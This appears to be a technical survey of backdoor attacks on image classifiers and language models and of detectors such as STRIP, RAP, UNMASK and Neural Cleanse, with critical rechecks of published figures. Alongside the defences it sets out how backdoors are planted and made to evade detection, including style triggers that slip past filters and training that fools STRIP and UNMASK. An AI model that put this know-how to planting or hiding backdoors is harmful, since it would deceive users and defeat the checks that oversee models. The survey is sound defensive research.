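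Ordinary facts can also trigger an instruction that someone has planted in an agent without changing its weights. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested 50 cases for each type of trigger condition. Instructions triggered by a time cue succeeded in 88% and 82% of cases on two Qwen 3.5 models, compared with 12% for those triggered by a particular tool call.

Style triggers also work on large language models. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) considered an assistant that reads emails and support tickets, with a backdoor that adds the attacker's text to its replies. On tasks the attacker did not know about when planting the backdoor, text in a Biblical style activated it at least 97% of the time on every model tested, while clean inputs activated it at most 2.5% of the time. Their other styles included legal and informal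 English, which are harder to treat as suspicious because real customers write that way. Wei and colleagues report that input filters had much more difficulty detecting style triggers than inserted words or sentences, and that style triggers easily evaded perplexity filters.

Liu and colleagues found the same with emotional tone. On TREC, they used ONION to delete words at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. An attack that needs two inserted words then succeeded between 2% and 50% of the time, depending on the model, while the emotional trigger succeeded every time on every model. They also tried a method that groups training examples by their internal representations and looks for a suspicious cluster, but it ranked poisoned examples no better than chance.

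None of these tests from 2025 and 2026 found a filter that reliably catches semantic or style triggers from the input alone. There is good reason to doubt that one exists for triggers that are ordinary facts, because the same sentence can be harmless to one model and a trigger for another, and the input doesn't show which. Style triggers are a little easier to detect, since the style may be rare in the user's traffic.

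More promising defences query the suspect model. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) replaces words in an input and compares the model's predictions. If the label stays the same after the meaningful words have changed, the sentence structure probably determines it. UNMASK, which measures how much each token affects the answer, was tested on a backdoor triggered by the word "Please", and Wang and colleagues report that it also detected ordinary-word and multi-token triggers designed to evade it. UNMASK could still miss a date used as a trigger, because it gives less weight to tokens that are predictable from their context. If "2024" has a probability of 0.15 after "Current year:" and 0.00001 in a blank prompt, its independence (the second probability divided by the first) is about 0.00007. Even a large effect on the answer would then produce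 a small suspicion score.

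## STRIP: testing whether a prediction survives heavy perturbation

STRIP queries the suspect model instead of judging the input alone. It relies on the trigger working on any image, which is what makes most backdoors useful to an attacker. If the trigger overrides the rest of the image, heavy changes to the rest should not change the prediction.

### Blending each image with clean ones

When an image arrives, STRIP makes $N$ copies of it and blends each copy with a different image, drawn at random from a small clean set. The suspect model then classifies all the blends. Gao and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. Without a trigger, the predictions vary from blend to blend. When the 8 has the trigger square in its corner, the model classifies all four blends as 7, the attacker's target.

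STRIP measures this with entropy. If the model gives class $i$ the probability $y_i$, and there are $M$ classes, the entropy of blend $n$ is

$$H_n=-\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i\log_2 y_i$$

and the score for the incoming image is the average over all the blends:

$$H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n$$

The entropy of a blend is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one class, and 3.32 bits if it spreads the probability evenly over ten classes. STRIP flags the image if $H$ is at or below a threshold.

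This formula doesn't quite match the verbal description. It averages the model's uncertainty about each blend but doesn't compare the predicted classes. If the model were certain that the four blends showed a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, each $H_n$ would be 0, and STRIP would flag the image even though all four predictions differ. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) describes STRIP as taking the entropy of the average prediction, which would be 2 bits in this case.

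STRIP therefore works only because blending usually makes a model's predictions uncertain. The effect is weak on MNIST, where clean digits averaged only 0.196 bits in the model with the square trigger, about the entropy of a 97% to 3% split between two classes. Clean images from CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, averaged about 1 bit, which leaves more room for a threshold below them.

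### A threshold from clean images alone

The user has no triggered images, so they compute $H$ for a set of clean ones and assume the scores follow a normal distribution. For a 1% false-alarm rate, they set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so that 1% of that distribution falls below it. In one CIFAR10 model the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27.

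The assumption fails at the low end, where the threshold lies, because entropy cannot be negative. For the MNIST model above, with a standard deviation of 0.074, the normal curve has about 0.4% of its area below zero, so no threshold can give a lower nominal false-alarm rate than that. A later version of STRIP avoids the problem by sorting the scores of 2,000 clean inputs and taking the twentieth lowest as the 1% threshold.

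The table shows the miss rates, in per cent, that Gao and colleagues found using 2,000 clean images, 2,000 triggered images and $N=100$. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Dataset and trigger | 2% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 1.1 | 1.85 | – |
| MNIST, heart | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR10, small trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR10, large trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
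| GTSRB, small trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The abstract reports an overall miss rate below 1% at 1% false alarms, which is true only as an average. The paper also states that misses always stay below 1% at this setting, but this is false for the square trigger. On the colour images, however, clean and triggered scores were very far apart. With the small CIFAR10 trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001.

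STRIP also detected a trigger made of a semi-transparent cartoon covering the whole image. The margin was narrow, with the lowest clean score at 0.0035 and the highest triggered score at 0.0024. Triggers this large reportedly evade Neural Cleanse.

Gao and colleagues timed STRIP on a traffic-sign model with $N=10$. Making the blends took 0.1 ms and classifying them took 6.025 ms, so the check took 6.125 ms, compared with 4.63 ms for the ordinary prediction. Ten predictions took little longer than one because the hardware processed them together. They describe the check as taking 1.32 times as long as a prediction, but a user who runs the two in sequence waits 10.8 ms, 2.3 times as long as without STRIP. On a server that is already busy, making eleven predictions per image instead of one would probably add more time than these timings suggest.

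Gao and colleagues found that ten blends were enough to separate all the clean traffic signs from the triggered ones, but even 100 blends did not completely separate clean from triggered images on MNIST.

### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

An attacker can make a trigger work only on certain source classes by also stamping it on training images from other classes and leaving those labels correct. The model then learns to respond only when the trigger and a source class appear together. Blending can break this combination because it obscures the original object and may add one from a class on which the trigger does nothing.

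Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP is ineffective against triggers that work only on certain source classes. In their CIFAR10 test, the trigger turned images from seven source classes into "horse" 98.2% of the time, but did so for only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered and clean images still had different entropy distributions. A defender with examples of both could have used the difference, but a real defender has only clean images. The test was also fairly easy for STRIP, since a random blend usually added another image from a source class. With a single source class, the difference in entropy would probably be smaller.

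The STRIP paper argues that an attacker interested in particular inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which need no access to the training process. But a source-class trigger works on every image in the class without new optimisation for each one.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* uses a different trigger for every image. On ImageNet (photographs) and MS-Celeb-1M (faces), its triggered images had much higher entropy under STRIP than those of the other attacks compared, presumably because blending disrupts a pattern made for one image.

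### An attack on the entropy itself

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against STRIP. They stamped a trigger on 600 CIFAR10 training images and gave them the target label, as usual. They then blended each one with ten clean images, gave every blend a random label and added the blends to the training data. The model learned to predict the target label for intact triggered images but to predict labels at random for blends. The attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 86.6%, compared with 87.3% for the ordinary backdoor. STRIP could not distinguish clean images from triggered ones because their entropies were now similar.

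The STRIP paper replies that a user would notice the clean images' abnormal entropy scores. These scores no longer followed a normal distribution, and all of them were above 3.0 bits, whereas they averaged 1.11 bits in the model with the ordinary version of this backdoor.

The reply is reasonable for this attack. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 3.32 bits, so the model was close to guessing on every blend, and a user could see that without another model to compare it with. A less extreme shift would be harder to recognise, because the user would have to know what entropy is normal for such a model. Average clean entropies in the paper's tests ranged from 0.19 to 1.11 bits, and the paper lists needing no reference models as an advantage of STRIP. A departure from the normal distribution is not a reliable sign of a backdoor either, since the entropies of a model without one can't follow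 that distribution exactly.

The high clean entropy was also only a side effect of the random labels, and a more careful attacker could try to avoid it. In *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors by overwriting parameters in a running system's memory. They report matching the entropies of triggered and clean inputs while keeping the original clean distribution. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), which lets the attacker choose any target class, also reports similar entropy distributions for clean and triggered images under STRIP. The reply therefore covers the attack that Gao and colleagues tried, but not entropy manipulation in general.

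### Backdoors that succeed only occasionally

STRIP becomes less accurate when the trigger is less reliable. In a follow-up paper, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested a public traffic-sign model whose trigger worked on 97.4% of images. At a 3% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed 7.3% of the triggered images. Some of these misses were harmless because the trigger had failed, but such failures can account for at most about 2.6 of the 7.3 percentage points.

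The follow-up argues that attackers have little reason to weaken a backdoor. An attacker who would accept a lower success rate could use a universal adversarial patch, which fools a clean model on many images and requires no tampering.

Riaz and Yu (2026), in *Low-ASR Backdoors*, planted ordinary backdoors in image classifiers, then trained the models further on triggered images with the correct labels until attack success fell into a chosen low range. Their attacker keeps a copy of the model, privately tries many triggered images on it, and submits only one that works. As attack success fell, the signals used by STRIP, Neural Cleanse and two other defences weakened until the backdoored models passed as clean.

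This strategy suits an attacker who uploads image files and can choose them in advance. It is much less useful for a sticker on a road sign, which has to work from many angles and in different light. Riaz and Yu also measured how useful the weakened backdoors still were by altering triggered images in gradient steps until the model classified them as the target. This took fewer steps than on clean models. But an attacker who optimises each image in this way is partly relying on an adversarial example, so the follow-up's argument still partly holds.

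### Replacing words instead of blending images

The follow-up, STRIP-ViTA, extends STRIP to text and audio. For text, it replaces 70% of the words in each copy with words from another clean text, choosing those that are frequent there but rare elsewhere. If there are only two classes, it draws the replacements from the class the model did not predict. On film reviews, this reduced the miss rate from 10.3% to 2.05% at a 3% false-alarm rate.

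| Text and model | Misses at 3% false alarms | Misses at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM (a recurrent network) | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Consumer complaints, LSTM | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Consumer complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.1% |

The paper's main figure for text is 1.1% misses at 3% false alarms, but the three results average 1.9%, and 1.1% is the average of only the first and third. Reducing false alarms also increases misses much more for text than for images, where going from 3% to 1% false alarms added few or no misses.

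Gao and colleagues compare STRIP-ViTA with Neural Cleanse, but their table has no text or audio results for Neural Cleanse. The table therefore shows that they tested their method on more kinds of input, but it does not show which method is more accurate on text. They also point out that STRIP-ViTA needs no reference models and tolerates larger and more numerous triggers.

The text results depend on long triggers. The attacker put seven trigger words into each 100-word review and ten into each 150-word complaint. If STRIP-ViTA replaces 70% of the words at random, at least one of the seven trigger words survives in more than 90% of the copies. A single trigger word would survive in only 30% of them. The other copies would behave like altered clean text, and their high entropy would raise the average.

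### RAP: adding one word

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by adding a word instead of replacing any. The method protects one class that an attacker is likely to target, such as "positive" for reviews. The defender picks a rare word, such as "mb", and changes only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Adding the word is meant to make the model slightly less confident about clean text without overpowering a trigger.

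Let $d(x)$ be the fall in the protected class's probability when the defender puts the word in front of text $x$. Using clean texts from the protected class, the defender adjusts the embedding to minimise the average of

$$\max(0,\;0.1-d(x))+\max(0,\;d(x)-0.3)$$

The first term penalises a fall in probability of less than 0.1, and the second a fall of more than 0.3. Once the model is in use, RAP adds the word to every input the model puts in the protected class and runs the model again. For example, the probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.75 for a clean positive review, but only from 0.99 to 0.98 for a negative review containing the trigger "cf". RAP would flag the second review because its probability barely changed. The threshold again comes from clean samples.

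STRIP works because attackers train the model to let the trigger override almost anything else in the input. Yang and colleagues inserted a trigger into strings of random words, and the backdoored models still classified at least 99.5% of the strings as positive.

The next table gives the miss rates for STRIP, ONION and RAP, in that order, with thresholds set for about 1% false alarms. The models are all BERT classifiers, and each triggered text contains one trigger word or one trigger sentence. For ONION, a miss means that the model still assigned the target class to the edited text.

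| Dataset | Rare word (STRIP / ONION / RAP) | Inserted sentence (STRIP / ONION / RAP) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.9 / 7.7 / 0.2 | 27.8 / 99.2 / 1.4 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 31.4 / 3.5 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 99.5 / 0.1 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 5.1 / 4.8 / 0.0 | 1.4 / 100 / 0.0 |
| Twitter (offensive posts) | 10.7 / 52.2 / 0.0 | 29.9 / 93.6 / 0.0 |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 72.8 / 27.7 / 0.0 | 82.8 / 98.7 / 0.1 |

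STRIP did badly even though Yang and colleagues gave it an advantage. They tried replacing between 5% and 90% of the words and reported the best setting for each attack and dataset. A user would need triggered texts to find that setting.

RAP also takes the least computation of the three at inference time. It needs two predictions per input, while STRIP needs 21 with the 20 copies used here. ONION needs one prediction plus about 230 passes through GPT-2 for an average IMDB review.

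RAP needs access to the model's embeddings, whereas STRIP needs only its output probabilities. RAP also has to be set up separately for each class a user wants to protect, and all five datasets in these tests have only two classes. Its highest miss rate in the main tests was 9.7%, on Jigsaw, against an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about RAP could train the model to be as steady on clean text as on poisoned text, which would remove the difference that RAP measures. They left that attack for future work.

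### When the output is free text

A classifier's entropy is easy to interpret because the classifier has a fixed list of classes. A language model gives probabilities for thousands of tokens at each position in its answer. Low entropy is weak evidence of a trigger in a language model, because if half the words in a clean prompt change, the answer should change too, but the model may be just as confident in the new one. Many answers also begin with the same few predictable words.

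Wang and colleagues adapted STRIP to the diffusion language models that UNMASK protects. They made 50 copies of each prompt, replaced half the tokens in each copy with tokens from other clean prompts, and averaged the entropy over the first five positions of the answer. Across their groups of backdoored models, the ROC-AUC ranged from 0.25 to 0.55, so the test was at best about as good as guessing and sometimes much worse. One likely reason is that each trigger was a single token, which the replacement removed from about half the copies. STRIP might do better if it were tuned by someone who hadn't developed a rival method, but confident answers to clean prompts would still be a problem.

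UNMASK needs to measure both the change in the predicted answer and the token's independence, because an ordinary word can affect a correct answer as much as a trigger affects a wrong one. For one backdoor that inserts chosen content into answers, the change alone gave an ROC-AUC of 0.50, while the product of the two measures gave 0.985.

The user sets UNMASK's threshold with 50 clean prompts. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold is the third-highest of the 50 scores. On average, a new clean prompt scores above this threshold with a probability of 3/51, or 5.9%, which fits the 5.2% to 7.6% that Wang and colleagues measured on models without a backdoor. Those figures are averages, and the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points across sets of 50 prompts, so one user could easily get 3% false alarms and another 9%. The 99.3% detection rate comes from a threshold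 fitted to the test prompts. With thresholds from 50 separate prompts, UNMASK classified between 94% and 97% of inputs correctly.

The check took between 0.09 and 0.95 seconds per prompt. Generating a full answer took 5 to 63 times as long when the model handled one prompt at a time, so refusing a flagged prompt early can save computation.

Wang and colleagues also tried to train a backdoor that UNMASK would miss, by penalising the change that the trigger causes in the model's first predictions. In the one backdoor they tested, this cut attack success from 82% to 6%. Hiding from UNMASK therefore reduced attack success much more than hiding from STRIP had, although a different training method might preserve more of the backdoor. Using a longer trigger was a more practical way to evade UNMASK. When the trigger was the phrase "beautiful butterfly gone", UNMASK caught only 61% of triggered prompts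 for the content-inserting backdoor, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Blanking out one word of the trigger leaves the other two in place, and inserted sentences get past ONION for the same reason.

Because UNMASK identifies the suspicious token, the user can try to remove the backdoor as well as refuse the prompt. Wang and colleagues froze one copy of the model and gave it 512 clean prompts. They then trained a second copy to make the same predictions when the prompts also contained the trigger. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, while the average quality of answers to clean prompts went from 3.57 to 3.56 on a five-point scale.

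## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing a trigger for every class

Neural Cleanse inspects an image classifier by trigger inversion. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, the model probably has a backdoor with that class as its target.

### A short route into one class

Wang and colleagues, who published Neural Cleanse in 2019, picture a classifier as dividing the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. Moving every other traffic sign into the "speed limit" region normally takes a large change to each picture. A backdoor creates a shortcut, because stamping the trigger on any image is enough. Let $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ be the smallest change that moves images of every other class into class $i$, and let $|T_t|$ be the size of a trigger with target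 $t$. Then

$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor. The trigger moves every image into the target class, so the smallest change that does so cannot be larger than the trigger. The second inequality is an assumption that holds only if the attacker chose a small trigger and no ordinary class is almost as easy to reach. Many of the method's failures occur when one of these conditions is not met.

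### Searching for a mask and a pattern

The search has two unknowns. The pattern $\Delta$ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ gives a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly to apply it. For the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and colour channel $c$, the altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c}=(1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c}+m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

Where the mask is 0, the pixel stays the same, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel. Values in between mix the two, so with a mask of 0.25, an original brightness of 100 and a pattern brightness of 200 give 125. A mask for a stamped square needs only the values 0 and 1, but intermediate values let the search adjust the mask gradually.

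Write $A(x,m,\Delta)$ for the altered image and $f$ for the model. To test whether class $y_t$ is a target, Neural Cleanse solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\ell\big(y_t,f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big)+\lambda|m|\qquad\text{for } x\in X$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images. The loss $\ell$ (cross-entropy) is low when the model confidently assigns the altered images to $y_t$. The second term, $|m|$, adds up the mask values, so a solid 4 × 4 square has size 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the search favours small masks over successful ones. Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that the final pattern moves more than 99% of the clean images into the class. This makes the sizes comparable, since a pattern could otherwise be small merely because it worked on fewer images.

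The search follows the model's gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Some papers still call Neural Cleanse a black-box method, perhaps because it needs no knowledge of the training data or the attack. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) classes it as white-box, and uses "black-box" only where the defender can run the model but not compute its gradients. DeBackdoor's own method works under that restriction. It starts from a random trigger, tries small random changes and keeps those that raise the attack success rate, occasionally accepting a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. The defender must specify which kinds of trigger to search for, such as patches or colour filters.

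### Finding the outlier

The search gives one mask size per class. Neural Cleanse takes the median size, measures how far each class is from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class with mask size $s$ is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Medians are useful because a few backdoored classes barely affect them. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, although the more classes a model has, the more likely it is that at least one clean class will be flagged by chance.

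In one backdoored traffic-sign model with 43 classes, the median size was 64.47 and the scaled deviation was 13.24. Class 33 needed a mask of only 16.12, so its index was

$$\frac{64.47-16.12}{13.24}=3.65$$

In this model, Neural Cleanse would have flagged any class with a mask smaller than about 38, and only class 33 had one. Its mask was almost exactly the size of the trigger that Wang and colleagues used for traffic signs, a 4 × 4 square.

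### Six backdoored models

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by poisoning 10% to 20% of the training images with a white square. The other two came from an earlier attack, Trojan Attack, which uses a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. The table compares the mask sizes of each attacker's trigger and its reconstruction.

| Model | Classes | Attacker's trigger | Reconstructed trigger |
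|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The two Trojan Attack models share a clean counterpart, so only five clean models were tested. Even if Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 40% of clean models, all five would pass about 8% of the time.

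Neural Cleanse also flagged 23 clean classes in the YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square, besides the real targets. Wang and colleagues consider these false positives harmless, because the classes are easier to reach and repairing them lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The false positives matter more to a user who wants to know what the attacker was trying to do, since the YouTube Face model would have 24 possible targets.

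In the four models with white squares, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the original. In the Trojan Attack models it appeared elsewhere and was much smaller, yet every reconstruction worked on more than 97.5% of images. Neural Cleanse therefore finds a pattern that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the attacker's trigger.

The difference affects how the reconstructed trigger can be used. Wang and colleagues built an input filter that flags images that strongly activate the same neurons as the reconstructed trigger. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it missed fewer than 1.7% of triggered images for the four white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the two Trojan Attack models. Retraining was more reliable. They put the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of a small clean training set, kept the correct labels and trained each model for one more pass. The attack success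 rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### From ten minutes to 17 days

Neural Cleanse repeats the search for every class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. The 43 traffic-sign classes take about ten minutes. On the YouTube Face model, each class took 14.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so all 1,283 took 5.2 hours. The larger Trojan Attack models could take up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes for each of their 2,622 classes.

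Most of that time goes into refining patterns that are already roughly right. Wang and colleagues therefore stopped the YouTube Face search early, once the list of the 100 classes with the smallest masks was fairly stable. They then ran the full search on those 100 classes and on another 100 chosen at random to show how large an ordinary mask was. This took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. It found the real target with almost the same anomaly index, 3.92 instead of 3.91, and wrongly flagged nine classes instead of 23.

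### Large, numerous and selective triggers

Wang and colleagues found that changing the white square to random colours did not affect detection, but enlarging it did. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse failed once the square was larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about 19% of the image, because the target class then needed as large a mask as the other classes. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for YouTube Face. Ordinary classes tend to need larger masks in models with more classes, so larger triggers can be detected.

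The mask measures the area and strength of a change, not how noticeable it is. A solid square covering a fifth of a picture is easy for a person to see, but an attacker who slightly bends the whole image changes nearly every pixel without leaving an obvious mark. This limit is therefore more serious than the experiment with squares suggests.

A second weakness appears when many classes have their own triggers, since a small mask is then no longer unusual. The outlier test became unreliable on traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, and on digits when more than 3 of the 10 were. In the traffic-sign models, the search still reconstructed the trigger for every infected class, and those masks were all smaller than the ones for clean classes. A careful user could notice the difference by looking at the patterns, or could retrain the model against all of them. When all 43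 classes had backdoors, retraining reduced average attack success to 2.8%.

If several triggers share one target, each run finds only one. Wang and colleagues used nine square triggers in different positions, all with the same target, and needed three rounds of detection and retraining to bring every trigger's success rate below 5%.

Triggers that work only on certain source classes are harder to detect, as they are for STRIP. Searching for a pattern that moves every class into the target may miss them, so the defender has to search each pair of source and target separately. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one pair of digits. Ten classes form 90 pairs, but the 1,283 faces form about 1.6 million, and at 14.6 seconds each the search would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggest that testing groups of classes together could greatly reduce this time, but they did not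 evaluate the idea.

### Searching among features instead of pixels

Inversion methods that search for patches can be accurate, but their accuracy depends heavily on the implementation. In TrojAI's image-classification round of February 2021, two teams' inversion methods had ROC-AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90 on the same models, while a third team's had 0.61. Reese and colleagues add that inversion can perform poorly on triggers that resemble normal patterns in the data.

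Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search inside the network. Their method, FeatureRE, splits the model near its end. The first part turns an image into a list of features, $a$, and the second part turns the features into a class. They observed that triggered images, whatever they show, have almost the same values on certain features. FeatureRE therefore looks for a mask $m$ over features and a set of values $t$ such that replacing the features with

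$$(1-m)\odot a+m\odot t$$

produces the target class, where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. This is the Neural Cleanse blend applied to features. A warp that moves different pixels in every picture can still be a single fixed pattern here.

Features, unlike pixels, have no natural limits, and extreme values might lead to any class. FeatureRE therefore trains a second network to alter real images so that they produce the required feature values. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the values must be similar across images, and the mask may cover only a small share of the features. If the reconstructed trigger works on more than 80% of images, FeatureRE flags the model. It does not compare classes, so it should still detect a backdoor when many classes are infected.

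Across six combinations of dataset and attack, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. On CIFAR-10, an older inversion method called K-arm classified every model correctly when the triggers were patches, but only 55% when the trigger differed from image to image. Half the models in each test were clean, so 55% is barely better than guessing. FeatureRE scored 98% and 95% on the same two tests, but only 65% against an attack designed to defeat it.

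### Disturbing the weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *BAN* that FeatureRE was less reliable. It failed even on simple patches with its default settings, so they loosened its limits before comparing it with Neural Cleanse and their own method. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each method judged correctly. The individual rows are for one network design, with 20 models each, and the last row is the average over three designs.

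| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Patch | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Slight warp | 55 | 75 | 100 |
| Different trigger for each image | 0 | 75 | 100 |
| Reduced range of colours | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Average, three network designs | 61 | 73 | 97 |

Neural Cleanse averaged 61%, with perfect or nearly perfect results on simple triggers and almost complete failure on some newer ones. FeatureRE did better on the newer triggers but worse on patches. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse results on patches to their producing weaker feature patterns than warps do, so a method tuned to find strong patterns can overlook them.

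BAN changes the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger. It multiplies each weight by a number close to 1, choosing the numbers to cause as many mistakes as possible on clean images. In a clean model the mistakes are spread across the classes, but in a backdoored one they tend to fall in the target class, because the disturbance activates the shortcut. To make the difference clearer, BAN also finds and removes the features the model needs for correct answers, so the disturbed model has to rely on the rest.

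BAN is fast because it runs one search for the whole model instead of one per class. On CIFAR-10 it took 56 seconds, compared with 298 for FeatureRE. On a set of larger photographs in 200 classes it took 19 minutes, while FeatureRE needed over two hours per class, or more than 400 hours in total. BAN also detected all 20 models with a trigger that worked on only one source class and varied from image to image, whereas Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE detected none. However, BAN does not produce a picture of the trigger for the user to examine. The limit on the size of the disturbance also has to suit the dataset, and Xu and colleagues used three different limits for their four datasets.

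### False alarms and weaker backdoors

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, retested several inspectors on models trained with just enough poisoned data to create an effective backdoor, which was 0.1% of the training images for the patch attack on CIFAR-10. Neural Cleanse still detected that backdoor and identified the right target class in 90% of trials. It did badly on clean models, passing them in 72% of trials on CIFAR-10, 62% on traffic signs and only 10% on a 40-class set of photographs. Its 100% score against the patch attack on those photographs therefore means little, because it also flagged 90% of the clean models.

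In the BAN study, by contrast, Xu and colleagues saw no false alarms from Neural Cleanse on 60 clean CIFAR-10 models. They gave it about 500 clean images, while Yang and colleagues gave it 100. With fewer images, the search may more easily find a small pattern that happens to work on all of them. The two teams' implementations may also have differed.

Yang and colleagues trace many errors to classes with distinctive features. A search for a pattern that makes the model predict "stop sign" can produce something like a stop sign, even when the model has no backdoor. They therefore penalise the search when the altered image's features resemble those of genuine examples of the class. A pattern that still works probably relies on a trigger. With this penalty, Neural Cleanse's detection of warped-image backdoors on CIFAR-10 rose from 26% to 54%, but its false alarms there did not fall.

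The penalty worked better with the detector MMBD, which looks for any input that puts a class as far as possible ahead of the runner-up. Together, they passed clean models in 96%, 86% and 88% of trials on the three datasets. They were less successful against an attack that makes a model misclassify one class as another and also includes triggered images from the remaining classes with their correct labels. With a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, those extra images reduced their detection rate from 96% to 70%, and that of Neural Cleanse from 94% to 48%.

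### Larger image models

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adapts trigger inversion to CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by comparing them with written labels. It covers the case where a customer pays a company to customise CLIP for the customer's own images. The company leaves CLIP unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the labels, and the backdoor is in that network.

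CLIP-Inspector omits Neural Cleanse's mask and lets every pixel change by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels. It searches for the pattern that puts the candidate class furthest ahead of the strongest competing class. The clean images used in the search need no labels and can show unrelated things. CLIP-Inspector flags a model if one class stands out for how often its pattern succeeds and how easily the search found that pattern.

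CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly, missing 2 of the 40 backdoored ones and flagging 1 of the 10 clean ones. Its ROC-AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, which is no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse tends to find triggers that change a few pixels a lot, so it is likely to miss attacks that change every pixel slightly, as some of these did. Checking 50 classes took CLIP-Inspector less than an hour, against six hours for Neural Cleanse. However, Jindal and colleagues always included the real target among the 50 candidates. A user without such a shortlist would have to check every class, which could take most of a day for a model with 1,000 classes.

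All these methods except the original MMBD need some clean images, which a buyer may not have. *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator instead. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, while the suspect model's gradients steer the result towards a pattern that makes the model classify images of one class as another. This restricts the search to patterns the generator can produce. DISTIL repeats the process for each pair of source and target classes, so the number of searches again grows with the square of the number of classes.

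## Reconstructing triggers for text classifiers and large language models

Neural Cleanse runs 43 searches on a model that recognises 43 traffic signs, one for each possible target. There are far too many pixel patterns to try one by one, but each search can follow the model's gradients from one pattern to a slightly better one. Text makes this harder because words are discrete. A pixel can become a little brighter, but no word lies partway between "film" and "cf". BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so a defender who had to try every five-token trigger would face

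$$30{,}522^5\approx 2.65\times 10^{22}$$

possibilities. At a billion per second, this would take about 840,000 years.

Generative language models add another difficulty. A sentiment classifier has only two possible targets, but a backdoored chatbot's target could be any text. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a planted seven-token slogan, "Micheal! He is the best". Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁷ possible targets of that length, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. Neural Cleanse's approach would require a separate search for each.

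### Searching among mixtures of words

PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from Purdue University's TrojAI team, make the search continuous again by allowing mixtures of words. Both were built for models such as BERT classifiers, which have few possible targets.

PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. An ordinary word is a list with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. PICCOLO replaces the model's tokeniser, which looks words up in a table, with matrix multiplications that give the same results. It then inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and uses gradients to adjust the probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences.

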